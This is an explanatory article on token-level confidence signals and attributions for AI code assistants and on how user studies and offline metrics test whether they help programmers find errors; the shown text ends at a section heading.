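# Do token-level explanations help developers? How explanation tools for AI code assistants are tested with programmers, and what the tests find

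## What token-level explanations show and what a developer could use them for

A code model is a language model that generates or analyses program code. Most programmers use one through an assistant in their editor, such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next line or function as they type. The model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, a symbol or a space. For instance, the function name `readFile` may be split into two tokens, `read` and `File`.

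A code model writes one token at a time. It takes in the text so far (the programmer's request, the code already in the file, and whatever the model has added) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats for the next token. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* that all language models share this structure, from simple models that count short word sequences to the large neural networks behind current assistants.

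Nothing in this procedure runs the program or checks it against what the programmer wanted, so the result can read like competent code and still fail. Token-level explanations are meant to help programmers find the fault by attaching information about the model's output to single tokens. The two kinds are confidence signals and attributions. A confidence signal is a number or mark on a token the model wrote, showing the model's confidence in that token or how likely the token is to need changing. An attribution is a score on each part of the request or the surrounding code, showing how much that part influenced what the model wrote. For example, an orange `>` in a suggestion is a confidence signal, while shading on the words of the request that led to the `>` is an attribution.

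### Confidence signals

Most confidence signals come straight from the probabilities that the model computes anyway. Write $p_t(v)$ for the probability of token $v$ at step $t$, and $y_t$ for the token that the model wrote there. The generation probability is simply $p_t(y_t)$. Surprisal is the same information on a logarithmic scale, so that unlikely tokens get large numbers:

$$\text{surprisal}(y_t) = -\log p_t(y_t)$$

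Entropy takes in the whole list of candidates. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more alternatives:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

The margin is the gap between the likeliest token $v_1$ and the second likeliest $v_2$:

$$\text{margin}_t = p_t(v_1) - p_t(v_2)$$

Surprisal and entropy are measured in nats when they are calculated with natural logarithms. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of how code models correct themselves, uses this unit.

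The same word can have different entropy at different positions in the text. *EARL* (2025), which studies code for designing computer chips, shows that the keyword `begin` has low entropy where the context leaves no choice and high entropy where the program's structure is still open. In that kind of code, high values occur mostly at tokens that govern control flow and timing, which is roughly where a human reviewer would look too. *AdaDec* (2025) had nine open models predict the reference solutions to 164 short Python problems token by token, and found that the higher the entropy, the further down the model's list the correct token tended to be.

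Edit probability is a different kind of quantity, because no one can read it off the model. It is the estimated chance that a programmer will change or delete a token, so the estimate needs data about programmers. Vasconcelos and colleagues collected such data on a small scale. They took suggestions from OpenAI's Codex model of June 2022, gave them to nine programmers with instructions to make the code work, and recorded which tokens each person changed, deleted or commented out. Six people worked on each task. The edit probability of token $i$ was then a plain fraction:

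$$p_{\text{edit}}(i) = \frac{\text{number of programmers who edited token } i}{\text{number of programmers who worked on the task}}$$

This only covers code that several people have already repaired, where a warning is no longer needed. The researchers built it as a proof of concept and suggest that a general version could learn from logs of what programmers do in their editors.

Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023), in *R-U-SURE?*, do without programmers altogether. Their method has the model write many versions of the same code and treats each version as something the user might have wanted. It picks one version to show, compares it with the others, and marks each of its tokens SURE or UNSURE so as to make the suggestion as useful as possible on average. In its simplest form the scoring goes like this. A token that the user keeps earns 1 point if its mark was SURE and 0.7 if it was UNSURE,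 since the user spent time double-checking it. A token that the user has to delete costs 1 point if SURE but only 0.3 if UNSURE, since the user had a warning. For a single token that the user keeps with probability $q$, SURE is the better mark when

$$q - (1-q) > 0.7\,q - 0.3\,(1-q),$$

which works out to $q > 0.7$. The weights are illustrative and the published system uses a more elaborate score, but the calculation has the merit of deriving the cut-off from what a false alarm and a miss cost the user, where most tools just pick a number. Johnson and colleagues report a better trade-off between correct and incorrect predictions than rules based on token probabilities gave. The method does assume good model calibration, that is, a match between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

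### A worked example

The following case is invented. A teacher asks a code model for a function that counts the students who scored at least the pass mark, and gets this:

```
def count_passes(scores, pass_mark):
    total = 0
    for s in scores:
        if s > pass_mark:
            total += 1
    return total
```

The function's only fault is that it uses `>` where "at least" requires `>=`, so it doesn't count a student who scores exactly the pass mark. Suppose the model had four candidates for the counter's name: `total` at 0.40, `count` at 0.30, `passed` at 0.20 and `n` at 0.10. Any of these names would have worked. For the comparison, suppose it had two candidates: `>` at 0.95 and `>=` at 0.05.

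| | Variable name `total` (correct) | Operator `>` (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Surprisal (nats) | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.28 | 0.20 |
| Margin | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A tool that marks every token with a generation probability below 0.7 will mark the harmless name and miss the fault. Switching to another signal does not help, since all four rank the two tokens the same way. Raising the cut-off to 0.96 does not help either, because the tool then marks the operator but still marks the name, along with every other token below 0.96. The later occurrences of `total` would probably not be marked, because once the name is in the text the model is likely to repeat it. A good edit probability would distinguish the two tokens correctly, because programmers who repair the function will change the operator and leave the name alone.

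### Why low probability need not mean an error, and high probability need not mean correct code

Vasconcelos and colleagues use variable names to argue that generation probability is an unreliable warning of errors. A new variable can have many good names, so each name gets a modest probability, and the same happens when a function has several correct implementations. Programmers read the highlight as "this may be wrong", but it shows only that the model had options. In one AI suggestion from the study, the error was a `1` where the code needed `-1`. The edit probabilities pointed to that spot, while the generation probabilities pointed to the function's name. In the experiment, highlighting by generation probability gave programmers no benefit over plain code.

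Sampling many versions, as Johnson and colleagues do, only partly solves this problem. If one variable has four different names across the samples, a token-by-token comparison will count most of them as edits.

The opposite failure, high probability on a mistake, occurs because models are trained to predict the next token, whereas correctness depends on what the finished program does when it runs. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) gives an example of two programs that the model CodeLlama wrote for the same task. One compares every pair of elements in a list and passes its tests, while the other compares only neighbouring elements and fails. Both have similar average token probabilities, which is unsurprising because a loop over neighbours is ordinary code, even though it is wrong for this task.

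They then measured how common this is, using four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests, CodeLlama's passing programs had an average generation probability of 0.962 per token and its failing programs 0.956. Among the least probable tenth of tokens, the averages were 0.703 for passing programs and 0.651 for failing ones, a real difference but with a lot of overlap. On BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks that make heavy use of software libraries, the order reversed, with averages of 0.943 for passing programs and 0.956 for failing ones. The reversal is based on only 75 passing programs, and two of the four models did not show it.

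Further training can make token probabilities more misleading. Developers of assistants usually put a model through instruction tuning, which teaches it to follow requests. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that instruction tuning raised the average token probability of OpenCoder's failing programs from 0.87 to 0.92, without detectably improving how well the probabilities separated failing programs from passing ones. It also raised the probabilities of failing programs from a second model, DeepSeek-Coder, but the separation improved somewhat.

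These signals do have some value, but *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) argues that people have been summarising them badly. One wrong operator can break a whole program, so the uncertainty that matters is concentrated in a few tokens, and an average over hundreds of tokens hides it. The study instead averages only the five highest token entropies in a program. With the model Qwen3-14B, this score ranked a correct program above an incorrect one in about 73 of 100 random pairs, where guessing would get 50. The choice of tokens also matters, since entropy over code tokens alone gave 72 of 100, while entropy over the comments gave 38, which is worse than guessing. The best signal in each of Rathnasuriya and Yang's settings scored between 60 and 70, so the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest.

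All of these figures concern whole programs, however. They help show whether a suggestion deserves suspicion, but another test is needed to find out whether the fault is in the high-entropy tokens. In any case, token-level explanations cannot mark an error of omission, such as a missing check for an empty list, because the missing code has no tokens.

### Attributions

Attention weights require the least extra computation of any attribution, because the model already computes them as it runs. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, each token's calculation draws on the tokens before it, and the attention weights are the shares given to each of those tokens. Researchers have disputed for years whether a large share means a large influence. In that debate, they settled on a distinction between faithful and plausible explanations, which applies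 to every kind of attribution. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output and plausible if it makes sense to people, so an attribution can be very plausible without being faithful at all.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this by making several small language models attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention to those words rose by 16 to 24 percent, but the models' predictions hardly changed in two cases, got slightly worse in a third and showed a mixed effect near zero in the fourth. The text was English prose, not code, and the researchers confirmed the shift in attention only over short distances but looked for effects over longer ones. Still, the result counts against treating attention as a measure of influence.

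Perturbation methods measure influence by changing the input and watching the output. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, describe the idea with a request to sort a list: if deleting the word "sort" makes the model write something completely different, "sort" was important. The trouble is that the effect of one word can depend on which others are present. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, deals with this by borrowing a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. It tries out each input part $i$ with every possible subset $S$ of the other parts and takes a weighted average of the difference that $i$ makes:

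$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all input parts and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the parts in $S$ are present. In another invented example, the request consists of "sort" and "reverse", and $f$ measures how similar the output is to the original output. Its value is 0 with neither word, 0.6 with "sort" alone, 0.2 with "reverse" alone and 1 with both. Adding "sort" contributes 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.7. Likewise, "reverse" gets 0.3, and the two scores add up to 1.

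Two words have four subsets to try, but twenty have over a million, so in practice the tools use a sample of the subsets. Even this is slow. In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026) estimate that one common version needs about 3,048 runs of the model to explain a single output from a 500-token input.

A rationale is a small set of input tokens that is enough for the model to make the same prediction. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) look for the smallest such set. Trying every combination is impractical, so they use a greedy search. It starts with no input, adds whichever token most raises the probability of the word being explained, and repeats until that word is the model's top choice. In their example, the word is "bark" and the set already contains "dogs". The search adds "loud" next because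 it raises the probability of "bark" to 0.41, while "hungry" would raise it only to 0.13. When Khati and colleagues applied the procedure to a small code model that had just written `else`, the rationale included `if`, `self`, an equals sign and a line break.

Ordinary language models predict poorly when words are missing from their input. For example, if GPT-2 is given only the word "the" from somewhere other than the start of a text, it predicts another "the". Vafa and colleagues therefore retrain the model on incomplete inputs first, so strictly speaking the rationale describes the retrained model rather than the original.

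A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the model's prediction. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021) developed these explanations at Facebook for models that review code changes and issue warnings. In their running example, a programmer has replaced a call to `genStoreHandle` with a call to `genHandle`, among other edits, and the model predicts that the software will slow down. If the programmer had used `genSimple` there instead, the model would have predicted no slowdown, so the programmer now knows which of the edits to look at. To find such changes, the method blanks out a few tokens, has a second model fill the gaps with natural-looking code, and checks whether the prediction flips. The code has to look natural because nonsense code can also flip a prediction, which only shows that the model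 is fragile. The method suits models that give a verdict, because it is easy to tell when a verdict has changed. For a model that writes whole functions, someone first has to decide how different the new output must be to count as a change.

None of these methods measures whether the output is right. Suppose the words "at least" had almost no influence on the `>` in the pass-mark function. According to Vitale and colleagues, this kind of result could mean that the model missed a requirement or that it would have met the requirement anyway. The programmer has to read the code to know which. Vitale and colleagues also doubt that single tokens are the right unit, since a heat map over dozens of word fragments is hard to read, and their own tool scores whole phrases of the request.

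### TokenScope, a tool that displays both

*TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) presents an open-source tool that shows most of these quantities on one screen. The user loads a model and types the start of a program, which the model then continues. The tool colours each generated token by its probability, from red for the lowest through orange and dark yellow to black for the highest. A chart plots surprisal, entropy and margin along the text. The user can click on a token to see the most likely alternatives, replace it with one of them, and have the model continue from there. In the paper's example, the user swaps `return` for `print` in a sorting function and gets a second version of the program next to the first. Esmaeili and Fard call this counterfactual generation. It changes the output and shows what the model generates next, whereas a counterfactual explanation changes the input.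 TokenScope also shows how much later tokens attended to each earlier one.

TokenScope's most distinctive feature is grouping. It parses the generated code and can average token values over expressions, statements, lines or blocks such as loops and function bodies. This changes which code a cut-off would mark. In the invented example, if the `=` and the `0` in `total = 0` each had a probability of 0.99, the line would average 0.79, which is above the cut-off of 0.7, so the false alarm would disappear. The line with the wrong operator would stay unmarked. Grouping can make a display less busy and easier to read, but it adds no information about whether the code is correct.

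The tool needs access to a model's probabilities and attention weights, which rules out many commercial models, and the grouping works only for Python. The paper describes what a developer could see but reports no user study, so it doesn't show whether this information would help.

### Three uses

The most obvious use of token-level explanations is finding errors. A programmer with little time to review a long suggestion wants to know where to look first. A confidence signal is useful for this if marked tokens contain faults more often than unmarked ones and the programmer finds the faults sooner. Attributions can help indirectly by showing that part of the request had no effect on the code.

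A programmer may also want to decide how far to trust a suggestion as a whole, and so whether to accept it, test it thoroughly or throw it away. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting or correcting it when it is wrong. An explanation that only makes people more trusting can lead to overreliance, where they accept wrong output. For this purpose, the explanation has to differ between good and bad suggestions, but it does not have to locate the fault.

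The third use is learning how the model behaves, which helps over weeks rather than within one task. A developer who notices that the model tends to miss conditions at the end of a long request can start putting them first. Learning such patterns from single explanations is slow, so Khati and colleagues pooled thousands of rationales and sorted the tokens into programming categories. The small model they examined drew on indentation and punctuation far more often than on conditions and loops.

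## How a study can tell whether an explanation helps

To find out whether the colours in a tool like TokenScope help developers, a researcher has to decide what developers should do with the colours, what to compare the results with and what to measure. Asking developers who have used the tool for a week isn't enough, because they may say the colours helped even if the colours made no difference.

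*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of explanations into three kinds. In the first, people who know the job do a real task with the explanation, and the researcher checks whether they do it better, for instance by finding more errors. The second uses a simplified task that keeps the essence of the job without its setting, so that lay people can take part. They might pick the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict the model's output. The third uses a formula instead of people. For code, this could be the share of known errors that fall on tokens the explanation marks.

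Tests on real tasks give the strongest evidence but are the most expensive, since they take hours of experts' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim think evaluation without humans is most appropriate once studies with people have validated the type of explanation, but they also allow it for methods that are not yet mature. Both cheaper kinds of test rely on the assumption that high-scoring explanations will also help in real work.

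Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested that assumption with photographs of food. In one experiment, participants predicted whether an AI system would say that fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate. In another, they answered that question themselves with the AI's advice. The explanation was either a set of similar plates or a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised. People who predicted the AI's answers preferred and trusted the similar plates more, while people who made the decision themselves preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it, as a programmer with a deadline can.

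### The errors and the task

An experiment on finding errors needs code with known faults. The designer can collect mistakes that a model made or plant some by hand. Planting lets the designer control how many faults there are and how hard they are to see, but it can make a confidence signal look much better than it would be in use. Suppose a researcher takes a correct version of the pass-mark function and changes `>=` to `>`. The model did not generate that `>` and may give it a low probability, so the tool marks it and the participant finds it. In the earlier example, the model wrote the same operator itself, and the tool left it unmarked.

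Using real errors avoids this problem, but the designer has to take whatever errors the model makes. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who used real errors, started with fifteen programming puzzles and kept three. The errors also come from one model at one date, and a newer model may make different ones.

The share of wrong suggestions also affects what a study can measure. If every suggestion contains an error, a participant who distrusts everything gets a perfect score, and the study cannot detect needless suspicion of correct code. If almost every suggestion is right, a participant who accepts everything scores nearly as well as a careful one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, and made half of the answers wrong so that participants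 could not do well by trusting them all. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because people who see errors that often may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

A study can ask participants to fix code, review it, or accept or reject suggestions. Fixing code is closest to ordinary work, and the researcher can run tests on the result. However, it mixes finding the fault with repairing it, and a single task may take ten minutes, so each person completes only a few. In a review task, participants point to faults without repairing them. This isolates the step where a confidence signal should help, and it shows where people raise false alarms. But asking people to look for faults also makes them more alert. Accepting or rejecting a suggestion can take seconds, so one session can yield dozens of decisions. But a person can reject bad code for the wrong reason, and programmers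 at work often accept a flawed suggestion because they intend to edit it.

### The comparison

A study needs at least a comparison with the same code without explanations, to show how many errors people find unaided. If people do better with explanations, the reason is still unclear, because colour might slow them down or make the tool seem careful regardless of which tokens it falls on. Testing an uninformative explanation as well can separate these effects from the effect of the information itself. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) describes a low-fidelity version, which has the style of an explanation but no connection to how the model decided.

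*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used both comparisons in an experiment on choosing the best age to claim a US state pension. It divided 189 people into three equal groups. After each practice question, everyone saw the right answer. One group saw nothing else, one also saw an empty explanation (claiming at 70 pays this person the most in the long run) and one also saw a useful explanation (this person will live long, so they should claim late and get larger monthly payments). In a test without help, the average error was 2.87 years with no explanation, 3.05 with the empty ones and 2.52 with the useful ones. The useful explanations clearly beat the empty ones, but on this measure their lead over no explanation could have been due to chance. If the study had used only the empty explanations for comparison, the useful ones would have looked better than they were.

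For highlighted code, the obvious uninformative version marks the same number of tokens at random. An earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, which *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed, showed one group a random heat map. Shymanski and colleagues consider random explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. They have a point, because random marks can draw attention away from the faults, so a real signal could outperform them without being any better than plain code. The comparison with random marks is informative if the study also includes plain code.

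When a study compares two signals, it also has to control how much code each one marks. A tool that colours half the code will cover more faults than one that colours a tenth, but it will also annoy people more. Vasconcelos and colleagues set their cut-offs so that one signal marked 203 characters and the other 205. Matching the amounts makes the comparison fair, but it may require a cut-off that no sensible developer of the tool would choose. Matched totals can also hide differences between tasks. In their study, the marks based on edit probability were concentrated in one of the three puzzles.

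### The participants and the clock

If the same people work in every condition, each person serves as their own comparison, which is valuable in programming because skill varies enormously. In the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants with less than a year of Python passed 8 percent of the tests on average, and those with more than five years passed 52 percent. But people learn, tire and start to guess what the researcher hopes to find. They also can't solve the same puzzle twice, so the designer has to rotate puzzles across conditions, and differences between the puzzles add noise. Using different people in each condition prevents habits from carrying over, but it requires many more participants. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, used this design with 173 programmers, some of whom saw AI-generated code with comments and some without.

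Time limits keep sessions short and recreate the pressure under which a quick pointer to the fault would be useful. But they also cut off the slowest times, so if most people in two conditions reach the limit, their average times will look alike even if one group would have needed twice as long. Vasconcelos and colleagues allowed ten minutes per puzzle, and 70 percent of participants in two conditions and 44 percent in the third ran out of time, so the differences in average time probably understate the real ones. Without a limit, though, patient participants may find every fault whether or not they have help.

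Professional programmers are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers often study students instead, but the same explanation may affect people differently depending on what they know. Palod and colleagues asked participants how well they knew each question. When people said they knew the answer, they judged the model's answer correctly 80 percent of the time without an explanation, and no type of explanation improved on that. When they said they could not solve the question, they were correct 47 percent of the time without an explanation and between 51 and 59 percent with one. The subgroups are small and based on participants' own ratings, but the pattern is a reason to be careful about applying results from beginners to experts. Experts may still be misled, since in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) expertise did not protect people from shifts in judgement caused by an AI system's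 design.

### What to count

The most direct way to test a tool meant to help people find errors is to count the errors they find. Researchers also have to count the correct code that people flagged or changed, since someone who flags every line will find every error.

If participants fix the code, the researcher can count how many tests it passes. This measure is objective, but the tests may miss bugs. For the pass-mark function with a pass mark of 50, tests with scores of 40 and 80 would succeed despite the wrong operator, because only a score of exactly 50 exposes it.

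Time is easy to measure, but programmers may finish sooner either because an explanation helped them find the fault or because they stopped looking after reading it. A time saving is therefore evidence that the tool helps only if the finished code is at least as good as code written without it.

Many researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own success, effort and frustration. The answers partly reflect how the task turned out. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who left out physical demand, found an average workload of 36 out of 100 for people who finished in time and 53 for people who ran out of time. A lower score may mean that the explanation made the work easier or that more people finished.

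Studies usually measure stated trust and usefulness with rating questionnaires, which are quick and cheap. The ratings record what people think of an explanation, which can differ a lot from how much it helped them.

### Measuring reliance: an invented example

In this invented example, a developer must accept or reject each of 100 suggestions, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. Without explanations, the developer accepts 60 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the developer accepts 66 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. The last column of the table adds another invented case, in which the explanation does help.

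| | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (of 70) | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 30) | 15 | 21 | 9 |
| All suggestions accepted | 75 | 87 | 75 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 75 | 87 |
| $d'$ | 1.07 | 1.05 | 2.10 |

The first explanation raises acceptance from 75 to 87, which a company might report as a success. But the developer has accepted six more right suggestions and six more wrong ones, so the number of correct decisions stays at 75. If accepting a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one, the developer is worse off. The explanation that helps leaves acceptance at 75, so a study that measured only acceptance would show no effect.

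The measure $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime") comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say yes. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice from AI. The hit rate $H$ is the share of correct advice that people follow, and the false alarm rate $F$ is the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

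where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$. Without explanations, the developer's rates are $60/70 = 0.857$ and $15/30 = 0.5$, which gives $d' = 1.07 - 0 = 1.07$. With the first explanation, they are $66/70 = 0.943$ and $21/30 = 0.7$, so $d' = 1.58 - 0.52$, or about 1.05 before rounding. The ability to tell right from wrong has stayed near 1.06.

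The idea behind the formula is that each suggestion gives the developer some impression of how sound it is. Right suggestions look sounder on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and $d'$ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The developer accepts everything above some threshold. A second measure gives the position of that threshold:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

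Negative values of $c$ mean a tendency to accept. In the example, the first explanation moves $c$ from −0.53 to −1.05. Developers trust the suggestions more but are no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

Counting correct decisions would have been enough here only because 30 suggestions were wrong. If the developer had the same two rates but only 10 of the 100 suggestions were wrong, the first explanation would raise correct decisions from 82 to 88. If 50 were wrong, it would lower them from 68 to 62. The study designer's choice of error rate can therefore determine whether the explanation appears to help or harm, even though $d'$ stays the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* makes a related criticism of studies that report only accuracy and agreement with the AI, since neither shows whether the threshold has moved.

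The distinction affects how to read a study by Palod and colleagues, who gave different groups the answer alone, the model's raw reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against. They conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But $d'$, which measures that ability, comes out from their published rates at 0.16 for the answer alone, 0.54 for the two-sided arguments and 0.57 for the raw reasoning. The raw reasoning also made people readier to accept any answer, while the two-sided arguments didn't change their threshold for accepting one. All of these values are rough because each group had only 25 people.

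The formula assumes that people's impressions of right suggestions vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones. It also requires a fair number of decisions about each kind, more than an experiment can provide if each person repairs only three programs.

Some studies also record what people would have done without the advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), participants give a first answer, see the AI's advice and can then change their answer. Giving up a right answer after wrong advice counts as overreliance. People who started out wrong may adopt correct advice or keep their mistake. Researchers can therefore see how often the advice changed a decision, whereas acceptance alone may only mean that the person already agreed. The design suits yes-or-no questions better than code, because a programmer who has already written a function has little use for a suggested one. Asking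 for a first answer can also change behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made the best decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation.

### Why stated usefulness cannot stand in for errors found

A developer who rates a tool after a task doesn't know which faults they missed. If an explanation leads them to overlook a bug, the session feels quick and successful, and they may rate the tool higher because of the failure the study should detect.

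Two experiments found that people's ratings of explanations did not match how much the explanations helped them. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who made their own decisions noticed the AI's errors more often when they saw similar plates, but they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. Shymanski and colleagues found that people who got useful explanations did better on the test than people who got empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI assistant. People with higher test scores tended to be somewhat more satisfied with the practice session, but that satisfaction did not differ reliably between the groups. People seem to have rated how well things had gone for them, regardless of how much the explanation had helped.

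The results from Palod and colleagues are more worrying, because helpfulness ratings in their study came close to measuring persuasiveness. People rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83 percent of cases, more than any other explanation. They also accepted wrong answers most often with it, 58 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent when they saw only the answer. When people called the model's raw reasoning helpful, they judged 87 percent of the answers to be right, but their judgments were correct in 56 percent of cases. When they called it unhelpful, their judgments were correct in 67 percent. Unconvincing reasoning often came with a wrong answer, so reasoning that people called unhelpful still warned them of errors.

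Ratings are still useful because they may predict whether developers will look at the explanations at all, and a tool that developers switch off can't help them find errors. It makes sense to measure both ratings and performance, as Cito and colleagues did when they tested their counterfactual explanations, although their three participants were too few to show how much the two differ.

### Small samples and null results

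Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power and call a result significant if chance alone would produce a result at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. By these standards, an experiment that tests each of 30 people under two conditions can reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or larger.

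The standard deviation here measures how much the difference between a person's two results varies from person to person. Suppose highlighting saves some people a lot of time and slows others down, so that this standard deviation is four minutes. The study will usually detect an average saving of two minutes. A saving of one minute would be welcome on a ten-minute task, but the study would detect it only about one time in four. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take nearly 130 people. Designs with different people in each condition have even less power. With two groups of 25, the study by Palod and colleagues can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.8 standard deviations, measured here by how much results vary between people.

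A null result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that a tool doesn't help, because a moderately good tool could produce the same result. Significant results from small studies also need some caution, because they can exaggerate the benefit. With 30 people and the same four-minute spread, the average saving must reach about one and a half minutes to be significant. If the true saving is one minute, every significant estimate will be too high by about 50% or more.

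Researchers who want to show that two conditions are practically the same can use an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest difference they consider negligible, and test whether the data rule out anything larger. Shymanski and colleagues used a margin of half a year to compare the group given empty explanations with the group given none, and concluded that the two groups' test errors were equivalent. That margin was generous, because the useful explanations had beaten no explanation by only 0.35 years.

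### Preregistration

Even an honest researcher can mistake noise for an effect when a study measures many outcomes. A study of highlighting might measure time, tests passed, characters typed, workload and several ratings. If highlighting affects none of nine independent outcomes, the chance that at least one will look significant at the 5 percent level is $1 - 0.95^9$, or 37 percent.

Before collecting data, researchers who preregister a study deposit a dated document stating their hypotheses, outcomes and planned analyses. Readers can then see how many hypotheses there were and which analyses came later. Later analyses are legitimate, but they are exploratory and need a new study to confirm them.

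The choice of outcome measure can affect a study's result, even when the measures seem interchangeable. Shymanski and colleagues scored the same test answers in two ways, by the error in years and by a bonus payment that fell with each year of error, to a minimum of zero. The useful explanations did significantly better than no explanation on the bonus ($p = 0.036$) but not on the error ($p = 0.073$). They reported both results, but less careful researchers could have reported only the bonus.

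Researchers can change a preregistered plan for good reasons, provided they disclose the change. Vasconcelos and colleagues registered nine hypotheses and later disclosed that they had replaced the analysis for one of them, explaining that participants had ranked the tools from first to third and the planned method treated those ranks as ordinary measurements.

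## Tests without participants: whether the marked tokens contain the errors

Marks that miss the errors are of little use to a developer, so it makes sense to check where the marks fall before recruiting participants. The check needs only a signal for choosing which tokens to mark and a collection of programs with known faults, and researchers can run it on thousands of programs. If highlights don't help participants in a later user study, the participants may have ignored them, or the highlights may have been in the wrong places. Researchers can use the earlier check to distinguish between these explanations.

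### Calibration and skill

If a tool gives a confidence of 0.8 to many lines of code and its model calibration is good, about 80 percent of those lines will be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a tool falls short of this. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right:

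$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_k - \text{average confidence}_k\bigr|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of predictions in bin $k$ and $N$ is the total. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average squared gap between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the line was right and 0 if it was wrong:

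$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, but a low score is easy to get when nearly all the code is right. Researchers therefore compare it with a lazy forecast that gives every line the same confidence, namely the overall share $r$ of right lines. The lazy forecast has a Brier score of $r(1-r)$, and the Brier skill score is the improvement on it:

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{B}{r(1-r)}$$

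A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, the lazy forecast has 0, and anything worse is negative.

Suppose three tools score a ten-line program in which two lines are wrong. The first gives every line 0.99, and the second gives every line 0.80. The third gives 0.90 to seven of the correct lines and 0.40 to the remaining correct line and both wrong ones.

| | 0.99 for all lines | 0.80 for all lines | 0.90 for seven, 0.40 for three |
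|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.19 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| Brier skill score | −0.23 | 0 | 0.53 |

The tool that always gives 0.80 has a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which line to read first. Only the tool with two levels of confidence is worth having of the three, even though its ECE is worse. Readers should therefore be suspicious of an ECE reported without a skill score.

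Most editors would turn these numbers into marks by choosing a cut-off. Precision is the share of marked tokens that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong tokens that have a mark:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{wrong tokens marked}}{\text{all tokens marked}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{wrong tokens marked}}{\text{all wrong tokens}}$$

The same definitions apply to lines. With a cut-off of 0.5, the tool with two levels marks three lines, two of which contain errors, so its precision is 67 percent and its recall is 100 percent. The other two tools mark nothing, so their recall is zero. Low precision wastes the developer's time, and low recall leaves errors in code that looks safe because it is unmarked.

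Many papers instead report AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off. Here, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct token has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5.

### Labelling faulty tokens by repairing the program

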